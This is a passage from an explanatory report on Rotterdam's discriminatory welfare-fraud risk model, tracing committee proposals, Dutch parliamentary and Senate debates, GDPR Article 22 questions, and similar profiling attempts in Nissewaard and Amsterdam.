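The committee objected to the old model's technique, xgboost, because it made selections hard to explain to the people selected. With a simple profile, a letter can state that someone was chosen because they are between two ages and live in a certain type of home. With xgboost, the city would have to write that some of the model's decision trees had selected them for their age and others for their living arrangements. Someone can dispute the claim that they live alone, but can hardly dispute a calculation spread over 500 trees. The committee thought such an explanation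 might also breach the legal duty to give reasons, though no court had ruled on this.

It suggested simpler methods, such as logistic regression, which gives each criterion one fixed weight:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated chance that something is wrong with the benefit, each x is a criterion and each b is its weight. A missed appointment adds the same amount to the right-hand side for everyone, whereas in the old model the effect of one answer depended on the others. A simpler formula does not fix poor data, and the committee made reliable historical data a condition. Rotterdam's old training data would not meet that condition because it came partly from tips and themed checks.

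Such a model might satisfy the city's demand for an explanation and still fail its standard on discrimination. Gemeente Rotterdam reminded the council in 2024 that the governing parties had promised in the coalition agreement not to use algorithms that base decisions, directly or indirectly, on data that can be traced back to origin. A strict reading of that promise could exclude almost any criterion that correlates with origin. The advisory board thought that some bias always remains, so no developer could prove that a model met this standard.

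To be worth using, the new model would also have to do better than drawing names at random. In the 2017 pilot, interviews with people the old model selected led to roughly 100 more ended or reclaimed benefits per 1,000 than interviews with the control group. A model with six criteria instead of 315 variables would probably produce a smaller gain, and the city's early attempt with only three variables did no better than chance.

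## What did parliament, the government and other municipalities do about risk profiling?

Members of parliament asked about Rotterdam's model almost two years before the journalists published their measurements. GroenLinks, a green left-wing party, sent the government 17 questions on 16 April 2021, the day after newspapers reported on the audit. DENK, a party that campaigns against racism, sent ten more on 22 April. Both cited the audit and asked what other municipalities were doing.

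DENK asked whether the interior minister could rule out that municipalities selected people by ethnicity, origin or nationality (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Baarle (DENK) aan de Minister* (2021)). It also wanted the minister to check every municipality for such indirect selection and to name the indicators the municipalities used. A national list of indicators would have been valuable, because in Rotterdam the alderman's public list of variables later allowed researchers to recognise many of the model's problems without running it.

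Raymond Knops, the interior ministry's state secretary, answered GroenLinks in June. According to the Tweede Kamer, he agreed that a model could become biased through characteristics linked to legally protected ones. But he had no overview of the algorithms that municipalities used. He added that he had received no indications of similar problems elsewhere, though without an overview he could have missed them.

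At parliament's request, the ministry was already checking risk models across government for improper use of nationality, ethnicity and place of birth. The check covered municipalities only where they took part in wider chains of public services. It could easily have missed Rotterdam's model, in which language could act as a proxy for origin.

### Who judges whether a model is lawful?

In December 2021, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP) asked the government whether Rotterdam's model met the legal requirements. She cited a report that Argos, an investigative programme of the broadcaster VPRO, had published four days earlier. Lighthouse Reports may have worked on that report too, since its *The Algorithm Addiction* names Argos as a partner on other Dutch stories about welfare profiling. If so, Lighthouse's work reached parliament more than a year before the 2023 publication.

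Interior minister Hanke Bruins Slot replied in March 2022 that this was not for her to judge, according to the Tweede Kamer. She said Rotterdam was responsible for obeying the law. The data protection authority could examine how the city handled personal data, and a court could rule on whether it used the algorithm lawfully. She declined to investigate which municipalities had similar systems, but said the government was working on a mandatory algorithm register.

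She did explain when a government body may treat people differently because of characteristics such as age or sex. It needs a legitimate aim and a suitable, proportionate method, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the aim. Differences in treatment based on ethnic background require very weighty reasons. Rotterdam might have struggled to show that it had no less intrusive option, because it was already selecting some people at random. It could have replied that random selection found fewer irregularities, but a court would then have had to decide whether the difference justified the model's effects.

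No such ruling came while the model was in use, and the regulator wrote to Rotterdam only in July 2023, about two years after the city had stopped using it. A lack of money may have limited the regulator's oversight. Senator Veldhoen of GroenLinks told the Senate in March 2023 that the regulator's budget would rise to just over €41 million by 2027, while the regulator thought it needed €60 million to €100 million. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, pointed to extra money for overseeing algorithms, which would rise from €1 million to €3.6 million. Veldhoen replied that she had an urgent letter in which the regulator called growth necessary. Van Huffelen answered that she had received no concrete request for a larger budget.

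People can only go to court over an algorithm if they know it affected them. Bruins Slot wrote that a municipality did not have to warn people before investigating them. But if an algorithm's output led to the investigation, the municipality had to tell them and explain how the algorithm worked, so that they could dispute any errors. Rotterdam's welfare recipients could not tell from their invitations that an algorithm was involved, and the model was too complex for an adviser to explain easily.

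### The Senate takes up the Rotterdam findings

The Senate, the upper house of parliament, debated government algorithms on 21 March 2023, about two weeks after the journalists published their stories. A working group of senators had been studying AI since September 2020 with the Rathenau Instituut, which researches technology and society. The debate was not a response to the stories, but the journalists' findings came up, according to the record of the debate, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*.

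Veldhoen cited the "recent revelations" about Rotterdam when she asked for an overview of all risk profiling by local and national government. Van Huffelen also cited Rotterdam as an example of what can go wrong, saying its algorithm had made single mothers more likely to be checked for fraud. A year earlier, Bruins Slot, a member of the same government, had declined to judge the model.

Van Huffelen said that the algorithm register would provide the overview Veldhoen wanted. It would include every high-risk algorithm, by which she meant every algorithm that processes personal data. Senator Recourt of the Labour Party had looked at the 113 existing entries and said he could not follow the technical descriptions. Van Huffelen acknowledged that the register was mainly useful to researchers and campaign groups. The register could give a national overview only if municipalities filled it in,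 and most had not done so by September 2024.

Veldhoen's main proposal would have amended the General Administrative Law Act, which sets the rules for government decisions, to require every decision to state whether an algorithm had played a part. The person affected would have had a right to understandable information about the algorithm's purpose, how far the government had relied on it, and what data it used. If the government failed to comply, the decision would have lost its validity. She took the idea from French law and compared it to excluding unlawfully obtained evidence from a criminal trial, which gives the police a reason to follow the rules.

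The duty would also apply when an official made the decision but had looked at the person only because an algorithm flagged them as a risk. Rotterdam's procedure closely matches this description. Veldhoen argued that such a law would have exposed the discriminating algorithms in the childcare benefits scandal and SyRI much sooner.

Senator Dittrich of D66 supported a duty to inform people but doubted the penalty, because a decision can be correct even if the government forgets to mention an algorithm. Van Huffelen had the same objection. She promised to look at the French law as part of a planned amendment to the Act, which was still at an early stage. She left open whether the government would adopt the duty or the penalty.

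The penalty would have done little for many of the people Rotterdam called in. Pepita Ceelie, for example, would have had no adverse decision to overturn, because her re-examination turned up nothing wrong. Being told about the algorithm when she was invited would have mattered more to her.

Senator Prins of the Christian Democrats asked how the government kept track of far-reaching systems that public bodies introduced under existing laws, without parliament discussing them. Van Huffelen said that existing algorithms would go into the register, where the regulator could examine them. Parliament would hear about high-risk algorithms when it considered a new law that relied on them. Rotterdam's model did not need a new law, because municipalities already have a general power to check whether people are entitled to social assistance. A municipality could therefore still introduce a similar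 model without a vote in parliament.

### Would a ban solve the problem?

Some senators had doubts about risk profiling that better disclosure would not resolve. Senator Verkerk of the ChristenUnie, a Christian party, pointed out that a probability model describes large groups and cannot show what any one person has done. Senator Gerkens of the SP gave the example of a system that scans four million people and wrongly flags 3 percent of them, which would be 120,000 people.

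Rotterdam's model made far fewer selections, but its score also could not identify which high scorers had a problem with their benefit. Whether its advantage over a random draw was worthwhile depends on who bears the burden of the unnecessary interviews.

Recourt wanted to forbid the government from using machine learning for decisions if people cannot see how the input leads to the result. Such a ban would appear to cover Rotterdam's model, at least if selecting someone for an interview counts as part of the decision. However, the city had told Knops in 2021 that its algorithm was not "self-learning", because training it always involved a human action. By that standard, much machine learning would not count as self-learning. A ban would therefore need a precise definition, or governments could avoid it by describing their systems differently.

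A ban on machine learning would also leave other forms of profiling in place. Dennis Wiersma, the state secretary for social affairs, told parliament in September 2021 that officials can apply a risk profile by hand, using a list of points to look for (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP) aan de Minister* (2021)). He meant this as a clarification, but it is also a reason to regulate the criteria and not just the software, because a caseworker with a list that includes poor Dutch could produce the same kind of bias as the model.

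Veldhoen also sought a change to the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. The draft covered predictions of criminal offences, and she wanted it to cover predictions of other breaches too, such as breaches of social assistance rules. The final law bans some crime predictions based solely on profiling. It classes AI that public bodies use to assess entitlement to benefits as high-risk, so they may use it if they meet the law's requirements.

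### When is a decision automated?

The legal dispute is partly about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal consequences for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that a law specifically allows with suitable safeguards. So if risk selection falls under Article 22, a general power to check benefits may not be enough to permit it.

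The data protection authority advised in October 2024 that automated risk selection does not need a specific law if a person then judges the case meaningfully. Rotterdam could make a good argument that its model met this condition, because the model only selected people for an interview and a person decided what happened to their benefits.

In the Senate, Veldhoen had argued for a stricter test. She said human involvement means nothing if an algorithm makes a selection nobody can understand and an official builds on it. In her view, the official should know how the algorithm works and be able to intervene before the government takes a formal decision. Rotterdam's advisers could probably check someone's income properly without understanding the model, but they could not correct an unfair selection, because the selection had already been made by the time they met the person.

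The disagreement therefore depends on which decision counts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Rotterdam also relied heavily on its scores to decide whom to call in, although staff first removed unnecessary re-examinations from the list. An invitation is less drastic than a refused loan, so the city could argue that being invited did not affect people significantly enough. Ceelie might dispute that, because the case stayed open for more than five months.

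Even if the city won that argument, it would not have shown that the model was lawful, because the ban on discrimination applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. Bruins Slot had made the same point in 2022, when she wrote that selection inevitably treats people differently and that the government must make sure this does not become discrimination.

### What happened in Nissewaard and Amsterdam

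Nissewaard, a municipality southwest of Rotterdam, stopped using an algorithm from the company Totta Data Lab in July 2021, three months after the Rotterdam audit. It acted on its own review, carried out by the Dutch research organisation TNO. TNO found that the program gave different results for the same data, so a person could appear on the list after one run but not after the next. TNO also found it hard to check whether the company met the requirements for using the algorithm, including those on transparency.

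Nissewaard's failure was more basic than Rotterdam's, because it could not rely on its system's results, while Rotterdam could at least try to repair its model.

Van Kent, an SP member of parliament, used the case to ask for an end to automated risk profiling of people under no suspicion. He also brought up the Rotterdam audit. Wiersma replied that he had no authority to stop municipalities and that he supported data-driven checks within the law, because they spare many people a request for information. He was willing to point municipalities to TNO's findings.

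Van Kent also asked whether people were now being treated unequally depending on where they lived. Wiersma did not think so. In his view, someone selected by a profile is in much the same position as someone chosen at random and has the same rights during the check. Rotterdam's executive later defended its re-examinations in a similar way, and neither it nor Wiersma addressed the unequal chance of being selected.

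Wiersma expected municipalities to learn from one another, because the law requires transparency and the public would find out if one of them stopped using a system, and why. Rotterdam's experience does not support this, since in March 2022 the interior minister was still describing the city's model as if it were in use.

The national government had also been involved in profiling. Lighthouse Reports and Argos found that data-driven projects had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods across the country. A group of ministries, steered by Wiersma's own, was at the centre of these projects. Their risk indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The projects were separate from Rotterdam's model, but they show that suspicion of single mothers was not limited to that city's software.

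Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to identify new applications for social assistance that needed a closer look. The developers left out obvious characteristics such as gender and nationality, used a type of model that people could inspect, and tested it for bias. An early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background too often, so the developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data.

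In a live pilot in 2023, the bias changed direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the project. The city had taken many of the precautions that critics wanted from Rotterdam. These did not produce a model worth adopting, but they allowed the city to discover the problem before adopting one.

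### From promises to practice

In the Senate, Van Huffelen had promised a national framework that would bring together the rules for government algorithms. Public bodies would have to test an algorithm's effect on human rights before using it and again while using it. The government would normally publish the results. She wanted a first version before the summer of 2023. She did not know whether the whole framework would become law, although parts of it restated existing legal duties.

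Those tests could catch a model that becomes biased after its launch, if public bodies carry them out. But in 2026, Gemeente.nu described the framework as often not applied in practice.
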